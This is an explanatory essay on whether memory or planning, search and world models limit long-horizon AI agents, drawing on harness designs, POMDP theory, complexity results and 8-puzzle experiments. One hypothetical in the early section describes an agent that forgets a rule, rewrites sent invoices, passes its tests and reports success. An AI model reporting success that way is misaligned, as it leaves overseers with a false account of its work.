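# Is persistent state enough for capable AI agents, or do planning, search and world models still limit them?

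## Persistent state and the question of what limits agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, and receives the result before it chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and run experiments, and some of these jobs now last for days. Jobs that long produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent loses parts of its history as it works. To carry information forward, engineers use methods such as notes files, summaries and databases. The information kept in these ways is called persistent state.

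Researchers disagree about how capable persistent state can make agents. Some think unreliable memory is the main thing that stops capable models from finishing long jobs. Others expect that an agent with perfect memory would still fail, because it plans badly or wrongly predicts the effects of its actions. Fixing either problem may also help little until the other is fixed.

### The agent loop and what it loses

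A language model turns text into more text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. The context window limits how much text the model can take in on each call.

The harness, the software around the model, turns the model into an agent. It sends the model the instructions, the task, a list of tools and the transcript so far. The model outputs either an answer or a request, for example to run a test suite. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again, repeating this until the job ends or the budget runs out.

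*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes models as stateless, meaning that every call starts from scratch. An agent at step 50 can use what happened at step 3 only if the harness sends the record of step 3 again. Many models also produce private reasoning before each action. Some harnesses drop this reasoning from later calls, so the transcript shows what the agent did but not why. If the harness keeps the reasoning available, the agent has retained reasoning.

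*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes three properties that the field tends to conflate: horizon, context length and long-term memory. Horizon is a property of the task, measured by the number of decisions or actions it requires. Context length is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which has it if information from one step or session remains available at a later one. An agent can therefore get through a very long task with a short context window if its harness summarises aggressively. Even a system with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

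An agent can lose access to information in several ways. In truncation, the harness cuts text, usually the oldest, from the transcript to make room. In compaction, it replaces much of the history with a shorter summary or encoded state, and the details this omits are lost unless a copy exists elsewhere. A reset starts a new context, and the agent keeps only the earlier information that the harness stored and loads back in.

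How much this matters depends on what kind of information is lost. Suppose a company gives an agent a week to move its billing system to a new database, and tells it on Monday never to alter invoices that have already been sent. By Wednesday, when its context resets, the agent has discovered that a nightly export job reads the old tables directly. It has also been diagnosing a test that fails about one run in ten, and has ruled out two causes and begun to suspect a third.

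The export job is part of the agent's record of the world. Without that record, the agent may delete the old tables and break the export on Thursday night. But the fact is also in the company's code, so the agent can find it again by repeating some work.

The rule about invoices is a commitment, meaning a goal, constraint or decision that the agent should keep to later. The agent can't recover the rule from the code, because it was only in Monday's instructions. Without the rule, the agent could rewrite every old invoice in the new format, pass all its tests and report success.

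The half-finished diagnosis is reasoning, and its loss is harder to notice. At best, the agent starts the diagnosis over. But the test passes nine times in ten, so an agent with a fresh context may well run it once, see it pass and treat the problem as resolved.

Patel (2025), a podcaster who writes about AI progress, describes a real loss of this sort. He reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often reverse a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it, even though the optimised code was still there. Constraints can be lost in a similar way. Chen and colleagues point out that a procedure that compresses history for relevance to the current task may drop a rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it.

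A stored item may not affect what the agent does. If the invoice rule is in a notes file, the agent may never open the file, or a retrieval system may search for notes on table formats and miss the rule. The rule may also enter the context among thousands of lines of logs and have no influence on the next action. Chen and colleagues report that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends. They also report that reliability falls as irrelevant sessions accumulate around the relevant one, well before a store nears its capacity.

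Retrieving a fact also does not guarantee that an agent will update its conclusions. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) divide persistent state into memory, the revision of beliefs, and stable internal commitments. They judge that current systems can fetch or edit information without reliably revising the beliefs that depend on it. An agent might reload the note about the export job and still follow a schedule it drew up before the discovery. Whether this is a memory failure or a reasoning failure is partly a matter of definition, and much of the disagreement below depends on the answer.

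### Planning, search and world models

Planning means choosing actions based on their later consequences. The billing agent is planning if it runs the old and new databases side by side for two days because it expects to need a way to revert. Search means generating several possible courses of action, such as three orders for moving the tables, and comparing them before committing to one. A world model is a representation that predicts what an action will do in the environment, for instance that adding an index will lock the invoices table for an hour. It may be a separate program or just what the language model learned about databases in training.

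Planning, search and world models depend on memory. Let *s* be the current state of the world, *a* an action, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that the world model predicts. A simple planner chooses the action that maximizes *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)), where *V* scores how good a state is for the goal. The agent's record supplies *s*, and its commitments shape *V*, since a state with altered invoices should score very badly. Planning over many steps applies *f* repeatedly, and search determines which sequences of actions to try.

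An error in any one of these can ruin the choice. If *s* is wrong, even a perfect *f* will predict from the wrong starting state, and getting *s* right is of little help if *f* predicts badly.

An agent can sometimes try an action and observe the result instead of predicting it. With a copy of the database, for example, it can try an index and measure how long the lock lasts. Chen and colleagues note that as search moved from lines of reasoning to actions in an environment, the difficulty shifted from how to search to how to evaluate each branch accurately and efficiently. Trying things out works poorly where actions are slow, expensive or irreversible, and it also requires the agent to remember what it has already tried.

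### How to test for a binding bottleneck

A binding bottleneck is the part of a system that would raise performance if improved alone, while improving the other parts without it would do little. To test whether memory or planning is the bottleneck, an experimenter needs to run four versions of one agent on the same tasks: the original, one with better memory, one with better planning, and one with both. The success rates below are invented.

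| | Poor planning | Better planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor memory** | 10% | 20% |
| **Better memory** | 15% | 70% |

Improving only the original agent's memory would add 5 percentage points, but the same improvement would add 50 points to an agent that already planned well. Similarly, planning adds 10 points when memory is poor and 55 when it is better. Someone who tested memory only on the original agent might conclude that it hardly matters, while someone who tested it only on the agent that planned well would conclude that it was the bottleneck. Each conclusion would be correct for the agent tested but not for agents in general.

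In this invented example, each improvement makes the other more effective, since together they raise the success rate to 70%, far more than their separate effects would predict. Adding the two gains would give 25%. If a run succeeds only when memory and planning both hold up, and the two fail independently, the effects should multiply. Better memory multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and better planning doubles it, so together they would triple it from 10% to 30%. The extra gain might arise because an agent that plans well keeps more useful notes, which could then help it repair a plan instead of starting again.

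So there is no single bottleneck in this table. Averaging each part's gain over the two starting points gives 27.5 points for memory and 32.5 for planning, but those averages match neither experimenter's result. Memory would clearly be the bottleneck if the original had instead scored 10%, better planning alone 12%, better memory alone 60%, and both 65%.

Real experiments can rarely separate memory from planning as cleanly as the four cells of the table do. A saved plan counts as memory but also reduces the need to plan, so adding one moves the agent along both dimensions of the table. Using a stronger model to improve planning probably also improves the agent's use of notes. And if adding memory doesn't improve performance, the experimenter still has to check that the agent retrieved the stored items and acted on them before concluding that memory doesn't help.

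### Persistence first

Researchers who put memory or learning first do not all mean the same thing. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce AI Research, makes the most modest claim. It holds that an agent must run continually without forgetting before it can learn continually, and that this ability lies in the harness. It does not claim that persistence comes before planning, though readers could easily take it that way.

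Their reason is that a long job outlasts the context window, the running process and the interval between human check-ins, and some component fails before it finishes. They therefore keep no information only in the context window. A checkpoint file describes the present state, a file of standing decisions records the human supervisor's answers, and other files hold the plan, the open questions and a card for each active experiment with its hypothesis, success criteria and stopping rule. These files cover all three kinds of persistent state and store each separately. The agent reads them after every compaction or restart, before it acts.

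An agent built this way spent ten days reproducing a published reinforcement learning result, with a person checking in once a day. It resumed from its files after 47 context resets, with no change to the model's weights. Nijkamp and colleagues call this an existence proof, not a benchmark, which seems right.

The campaign also does not show that memory alone produced the results. The harness required a written hypothesis before each experiment, and it called in a reviewer with no conversation history, which produced seven critical findings over thirty reviews. In one episode, three worker sessions ended without diagnosing why a training run was taking 958 seconds per step. The supervising session then wrote six ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and sent a directive every half hour. The step time fell to 180 seconds. This looks at least as much like search as like memory, and the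 campaign had no comparison run that kept the files but removed the steering.

Patel wants more than retention. He complained in June 2025 that models do not improve with practice as people do. He compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of instructions. No student learns to play from the page, however good it becomes. If he is right, an agent with a perfect notes file would still fall short of the skill a human employee builds up over six months. He acknowledges that software is an easier case, because so much of the work is already text.

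Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Patel that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In autonomous software engineering, he wrote, agents could not match people given three hours, usually because they were bad agents or simply confused. The three-hour figure soon became outdated. By 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that recent models had beaten its author's expectations. The author forecast that by the end of the year agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected them to manage tasks that take a person hours or days.

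This progress does not settle the argument between the two men. When work is easy to check, an agent can run tests to find out what its actions do, so it relies less on its world model. A code repository also preserves much of the record. Easily checked software may be the kind of work in which both weaknesses matter least.

Patel's view has changed only a little. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still treated learning from experience as the central gap and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. But he expected it to arrive gradually, as learning from examples in the prompt did. He also predicted that by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning, he would be naming other missing pieces. On this view, continual learning is the current bottleneck in a series.

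Others in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take the broadest version of the position in *A Definition of AGI*. They adapt a theory of human intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and call long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on it and 7 out of 10 on the reasoning ability that includes planning. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component, however good the other parts are. They also dismiss very long context windows as a workaround that fails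 once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

The scores cannot establish that. The framework grades each ability separately and adds the grades, so it never measures how improving one ability affects another, and the engine analogy is an assumption about how abilities combine. Hendrycks and colleagues say that abilities depend on one another and warn that the total can hide a critical failure. They also list world models among the remaining barriers, although their framework tests these only through spotting implausible events in video. The Salesforce campaign suggests that short, well-kept files can sustain at least one ten-day job, regardless of what happens with long context windows.

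As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not visibly revised their diagnosis, and their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that closing the remaining gaps would mostly take business-as-usual research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the Hendrycks paper, wrote in a later note that newer models had made him more confident in a forecast that gave even odds of reaching 95 points out of 100 by the end of 2028.

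### Planning or world models as the deeper lack

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that language models produce plausible plans by something close to retrieval and cannot reliably check them. Kambhampati's group reasoned that a model spends about the same computation on each word however hard the problem is, whereas real planning takes longer on harder problems. Better memory would not solve this, because the puzzles used as evidence fit in a single prompt. The group proposed letting the model suggest plans and having outside programs verify them.

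Reasoning models weaken the point about computation, because they can produce more text on harder problems before answering. In autumn 2024, Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1 and reported a large improvement that still shrank as the problems got larger. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the case that planning limits agents now depends more on the argument about verification than on any particular failure.

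Yann LeCun thinks agents need memory, but that remembering the past is of limited use to a system that cannot predict what comes next. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent with a memory module and a learned world model. The agent imagines sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict their outcomes, and picks the sequence that minimizes a cost function. LeCun thinks people and animals learn how the world behaves largely by watching it, and that a system trained to continue text misses most of that. He has kept this view, and in late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds world models.

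### The whole pipeline

Chen and colleagues argue that success on long tasks depends on the whole pipeline, from planning and memory through execution and recovery to training and evaluation, rather than on any single component. Their reasons fit the notation above. The information available when an agent makes or revises a plan limits how good the plan can be. Search needs something to search over, which is often a world model. They also cite a comparison of memory mechanisms in which how far ahead a world model could usefully plan depended on how far back its memory reached.

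The survey dates from mid-2026 and reviews existing literature without adding new experiments. One annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule. The survey counts 397 papers on memory and 182 on planning, of which 11 concern world models and 9 concern search. These counts reflect where researchers have spent their time, and the survey warns against reading them as a measure of difficulty.

Early in the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the harness is often the binding constraint, since the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. But in their discussion, they call dividing credit between model and harness the most consequential open measurement problem they found, and say that their corpus lacks the controlled comparison needed to solve it. The later statement is safer, because a better harness can improve memory, planning and error recovery all at once, and a higher score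 alone does not show which of them the agent was missing.

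## What theory says about memory, planning and world models

A theorist can change an agent's memory while leaving its planning and its knowledge of the environment alone, which experimenters rarely manage. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor that ends in two doors. A lamp at the start lights up on the left or the right to show which door is correct, but the agent can't see the lamp from the doors. If it goes through the wrong door, the run ends. An agent with no memory picks the correct door half the time, however well it plans, while an agent that remembers one bit, left or right, can pick it every time.

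The usual mathematical framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers. A POMDP has six parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world. In the corridor, a state combines the agent's position with the fact of which door is correct.
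- *A*, the actions open to the agent.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- Ω, the observations the agent can receive.
- *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), the probability that the agent observes *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations instead of the state itself, and different states can produce the same observation. At the end of the corridor, for example, the agent observes the same thing whether left or right is correct.

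An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must treat situations that look alike in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues note that acting at random helps somewhat, because it keeps the agent from repeating a useless loop forever. But to act effectively, the agent must use its memory of earlier actions and observations.

### How much an agent needs to remember

Suppose now that the lamp is faulty and lights up on the correct side only 80% of the time, independently at each look. The agent should then keep a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it computes a new belief *b*′ for each state *s*′:

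*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum over all the states *s* that the agent might have been in gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor *O* weights each probability by how well that state fits the observation. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the left door is correct. Looking at the lamp doesn't change which door is correct, so the prediction step doesn't change the belief. If the left lamp lights up, the belief in "left" becomes 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.8. If the left lamp lights up again, the belief rises to 0.94. An agent that saw left, right, left and left would arrive at the same 0.94, because one left and one right cancel out. These two agents have different histories, but they have no reason to act differently.

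The future depends only on the current state and on what the agent does next, so the past matters only for what it reveals about the current state. A correctly computed belief state already contains all of that information, so no further memory of the past could improve the agent's best choice. Theorists therefore call the belief state a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling and colleagues credit the result to earlier work, including a 1973 paper by Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik.

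The result gives compaction a theoretical basis. In principle, a harness can replace a transcript of any length with a summary and lose nothing, provided the summary preserves the belief state. Preserving only the most likely state isn't enough. An agent that gives the left door a 0.8 probability of being correct would raise its chance of success from 80% to about 90% by looking at the lamp twice more. At 0.94, two more looks wouldn't help, since even two contrary signals would only bring the agent back to even odds. If the summary reads only "the left door is correct," the agent can't tell which of these situations it is in.

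The update also requires a world model, because the agent can't calculate *b*′ without *T* and *O*. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, of which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end stops the agent. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the three non-goal squares. After two attempts to move east without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square is 0.74. It has seen the same thing every time, so it can work out its probable position only by combining a memory of its moves with knowledge of how moves work. If it had misjudged how often moves fail, it would have reached the wrong belief even with a perfect record of the same events.

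Sufficiency covers only one of the three kinds of persistent state, the record of the world. Commitments belong in *R*, which the framework treats as fixed and always available. An agent that forgot the rule about sent invoices would be solving a different POMDP. The framework leaves out unfinished reasoning because an ideal agent can repeat any calculation without using time or compute. A real agent has limited amounts of both, so a saved plan may help it a great deal even though it adds nothing to its beliefs.

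### Why perfect memory does not make choosing easy

Now suppose the lamp works and the correct door leads to a maze. The agent must choose between two doors 20 times, and only one sequence of choices leads to the exit. A wrong turn ends the run. Each room has a number on the wall, and the agent carries a complete map.

The maze adds nothing to what the agent has to remember. It still needs one bit from the lamp, and the room numbers show it where it is. But an agent that guesses its way through will reach the exit only once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. To do better, it has to search the map for a route. The four combinations of memory and search give these success rates:

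| | Guesses in the maze | Searches the map |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgets the lamp** | 1 in 2,097,152 | 50% |
| **Remembers the lamp** | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |

Memory doubles the success rate in both columns, but an experimenter would probably notice the improvement only in the right-hand one. Over a thousand runs, an agent that guesses in the maze would almost certainly score zero with or without memory.

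How much the agent has to search depends on the map. If the map marks the exit, the agent can trace the route backwards in 20 steps. If the map only lists what lies behind each door, the agent may have to check all million routes. A computer program can do that in moments, but a language model writing out each route in words cannot. With 40 choices, there would be about a trillion routes.

Complexity theory describes how such work grows with the size of the problem. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that when the agent always knows the current state, finding an optimal policy is complete for the class P. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its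 class. Running many processors at once probably can't greatly speed up solving problems that are complete for P.

This favourable result assumes that the input lists every state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* distinguishes this case from one where a few variables and rules describe the states. The maze has about two million rooms, so its list is long but manageable, and every further choice doubles it. Real environments are usually described in the second way. For example, a schema and some code describe every possible state of a company's database without listing them. For some very concise descriptions, no algorithm can find the optimal policy in polynomial time, according to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*.

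The problem becomes much harder when the agent sees only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that, for a limited number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that these problems need more than polynomial time, though no one has proved it.

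The difficulty arises because a plan must now specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Kaelbling and colleagues represent such a plan as a tree that branches at each observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three steps and more than two billion for five. Planners can discard most of these because, for every belief state, some other plan does at least as well. Kaelbling's group developed an algorithm that avoids generating many of the discarded plans, but the growth remains in the worst case.

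Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent with unlimited time to prepare but only polynomial time and memory during the run. They found that even this agent most likely could not always carry out an optimal policy, so a file of stored plans can't replace planning in general, however carefully it is prepared. An agent that receives no observations faces a somewhat easier problem, because its plan is a fixed sequence of actions. That problem is complete for NP, a class within PSPACE.

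Finding the best policy remains hard even when the agent is restricted to compact ones. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this problem in a class between NP and PSPACE, for which no efficient method is known. In a 1999 paper on learning to act from beliefs, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that computing or even storing a full belief state is also intractable in large problems, though an approximation can often stay close to the true one. Maintaining an ideal memory may therefore take a great deal of computation before any planning begins.

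Some planning questions have no general solution when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether any plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. According to their later article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, this result applies when the agent must act over an infinite or indefinite horizon and has only probabilistic information about the state.

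This result does not apply to an agent with a fixed limit on its number of steps, because a computer could in principle check every plan that fits within the limit. Nor does it apply to an agent that discounts later rewards and accepts a nearly optimal plan, since the agent can ignore everything after some point and lose little reward. Whether an algorithm exists also depends on the exact question. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) includes a proof that, for ordinary POMDPs with a goal state, an algorithm can decide whether some policy can reach the goal.

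All these results concern exact answers to the hardest cases. They rule out a general argument that perfect memory is enough for an agent to choose well. Moving a billing system may still be tractable, since most real tasks have structure that a planner can exploit, and a good enough plan will do.

### When the agent has no map

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates three problems. Control is choosing actions when the state is visible and the dynamics are known, estimation is inferring a hidden state, and learning is working out unknown dynamics. In the example, the maze with its map calls for control and the lamp calls for estimation. Without the map, the agent has to learn where the doors lead.

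If a wrong turn still ends the run, neither memory nor search can help on the first attempt, because the agent has nothing to remember and nothing to search. If each dead end instead returns the agent to the start of the maze, an agent that remembers every route it has tried needs about 524,000 attempts on average, while one that picks at random each time, without memory, needs about 1,049,000. Perfect memory therefore halves the average number of attempts, but that number is still impractically large.

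If the maze has a pattern, such as a worn handle on every correct door, an agent that notices it after a few rooms can walk straight to the exit. The agent has learned a world model that applies to rooms it has never seen. It still needs memory to carry the rule from one attempt to the next, but a list of failed routes would not have given it the rule.

Theorists can fit this into the POMDP framework by making the unknown map part of the state. The belief state is then sufficient again, but it has to include a probability for each of about a million possible mazes. Because it covers both the current room and the maze, the distinction between memory and world model is partly a matter of labeling. For example, the note "door 14 leads nowhere" records what the agent found and also predicts what it would find if it tried the door again.

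Planning also changes, because some actions are now worth taking for the information they reveal. The framework doesn't separate these from actions that change the world, since most actions do both. An optimal agent weighs the two effects together, which is harder than searching a map it already has.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The example above was built so that the agent needed a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained.

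What this means depends on how a world model is defined, and the field has no agreed definition. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), distinguishes models mainly for understanding the present situation from models mainly for predicting what comes next. Richens and colleagues use the predictive sense and define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities, *T* in the notation above, whose error has a known limit.

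They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state. The agent is also deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Each subgoal specifies states to reach or actions to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can chain subgoals in sequence or join alternatives with "or", and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

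Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 90% of the time and *δ* is 0.2, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Their method recovers a transition probability by giving the agent a choice of two bets. Imagine a door that sticks and opens on 70% of pulls. If the agent starts with action *a*, it must then pull the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times. If it starts with action *b*, the door must open more than *k* times in the ten pulls. Nothing the agent does after its first action can improve its odds, so the first action shows which bet it has taken.

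The experimenter repeats the offer with increasing values of *k*. When *k* is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent starts with *b*. When *k* is 7, there is a 62% chance of at most seven openings, so the agent starts with *a*. From the switch at 7, the experimenter can estimate that the door opens 7 times in 10, using only the agent's choices.

An agent with a *δ* of 0.2 would still have to switch at 7, because for each *k* the worse bet is less than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. With a *δ* of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, the error obeys

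|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

where *P* is the true transition probability and *P̂* is the estimate. The limit on the error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Ten pulls of the door make a goal of depth 21, since each pull counts as two subgoals and the first action as one more. With a *δ* of 0.2, the formula then guarantees an error of at most 0.16. For 500 pulls, the limit falls to 0.023. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within 0.065 at that depth.

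Rare events are an exception. If a door jams once in a thousand pulls, the limit on the error at 500 pulls is about 0.0016, larger than the probability itself. The agent could behave as if the door never jammed and still meet the theorem's requirements. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect or works over finite depths doesn't have to learn every unlikely transition, though some of those transitions may matter most in practice.

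Requiring the agent to do well on every goal is a very strong assumption, but the proof uses only a small family of bets like the ones above. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that fall short of this requirement, training them on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Their average performance still improved with more training, and the average error in the recovered models fell at about the rate the formula predicts. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment.

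A second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability. To open a door on the next pull, for example, it only needs to know which door is most likely to open, and it would choose the same door whether the probabilities were 70% and 40% or 99% and 1%. An agent needs a world model when it must compare sequences of steps, where choosing greedily one step at a time can fail.

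### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor. The agent can't see the lamp from the doors, which violates the assumption of full observation, and it can't return from a wrong door, so some states are unreachable from others. Richens and colleagues say that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible in a partially observed world. Any agent that loses part of its context is in this situation, so we can learn little from the theorem about how much such an agent must remember.

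*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to partial observation and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, *δ* must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For ten pulls of the sticking door and a *δ* of 0.2, the limit on the error rises from 0.16 to about 0.37, though it still shrinks towards zero as the number of pulls grows.

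The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that once the agent has chosen a bet, wandering at random will eventually bring it to the door as often as necessary, and its chance of winning is the same as if it had navigated perfectly. It only has to know the odds at the start. The optimal policy in the proof doesn't use any observations, so it doesn't need to remember them.

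Cifuentes also notes that the goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, the result would fail in a world where everything looks the same. Penalising slow progress might also undermine the result, because random wandering would no longer be optimal. The extension is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that a capable agent must track hidden facts such as which lamp was lit.

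An agent can contain a world model without using it. A hypothetical agent could be a giant table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from it by offering bets, yet the agent would never predict anything or compare two courses of action. No such table could exist for deep goals, because the number of possible goals grows far too quickly with depth, so a real agent would need something more compact. The theorem doesn't establish that the compact alternative would involve search. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it.

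An agent can have an excellent world model and still fail because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that an accurate model is in principle enough to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. That is true only if computation is unlimited, and the complexity results above show how much computation this can take. A proof that every very general agent has a good world model therefore doesn't show that the world model is what limits a particular agent that is failing now.

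Richens and colleagues conclude on their conference poster for *General agents need world models* that there is "No model-free path to AGI". They regard their result as a reason to consider building agents around an explicit world model, as Yann LeCun wants to do. The result supports LeCun's critics equally well, because if any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, then training a language model to achieve many kinds of goals might produce one without anybody designing it. The theorem can't show which method would produce a general agent sooner.

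Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent has no guarantee of success on long tasks in some domains, because the environment is too complex or there is too little data to learn an accurate model in advance. An agent there will have to learn some of the dynamics as it works, and it can't learn them faster than the environment responds. To benefit from what it learned after a reset, it would need to have stored it.

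## Tests that give the model the full state and leave it to plan

An experimenter can test planning with little interference from memory by putting the current state, the rules and the goal into a single prompt. The model then has both *s* and *f*, in the notation used earlier, and only has to find a good sequence of actions. If it fails, forgetting the initial state can't be the cause.

A model given the full state may still lose track of how each action in its plan would change that state. The prompt contains only the starting state, so the model has to work out the later ones itself. Similarly, a chess player who can see the whole board may still misjudge where the pieces will be in five moves. A plan can therefore fail because the model searched poorly or because it mispredicted a later state, and a low score alone doesn't show which.

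### Sliding tiles

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one blank square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. This is one of their puzzles:

| blank | 7 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | **1** | **6** |
| **8** | **4** | **5** |

The player has to arrange the tiles so that the rows read 1 2 3, then 4 5 6, then 7 8 and the blank. The shortest solution from this board takes 22 moves, and no solvable board needs more than 31.

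Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random puzzles of varied difficulty to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Without code or other tools, each model had to write a complete list of moves within 30 minutes. A program then applied the moves and counted the attempt as a failure if any move was illegal or led back to an earlier board.

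With only the rules in the prompt, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles. It solved 22% when the prompt included worked examples, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a search that estimates the distance to the goal and skips boards it has already seen. No other model exceeded 8% with any prompt. Gemini and Llama failed mainly by proposing illegal moves, which suggests they had lost track of the board.

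The models then got up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last legal board they had reached. In the most generous version, the prompt explained the previous error and gave the length of the shortest solution from that board. This raised GPT-5-Thinking's total to 68%. On average, its solutions took 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

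Some of the improvement came from saved progress and extra attempts. Gemini went from 2% to 18% when it continued from its last legal board without an explanation or hint, and it scored no higher with any form of feedback. A saved board is a small piece of persistent state, so even this planning test depends partly on what the harness saves.

### Supplying the board at every move

Schepanowski and Ling next tried to remove the model's need to track state altogether. A program kept the board and showed the model the current position, the legal moves and the previous move. The model chose one move, the program made it, and the process repeated up to 50 times.

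No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, Gemini in 92% of trials and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept going until it ran out of moves. It averaged nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle, but these brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the state.

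The board is the full state, so an ideal player would need no memory. It could solve the puzzle from scratch on every turn, play the first move of a shortest solution and never loop, but none of the models managed this.

But a model with limited computation benefits from a saved plan, and here it had none. The prompts in the paper's appendix show that each call contained only the same instructions, the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. If GPT-5-Thinking worked out a 30-move solution in its private reasoning and replied with the first move, the next call would not include the other 29. The model would have to search again, and might well find a different solution that began by undoing that move.

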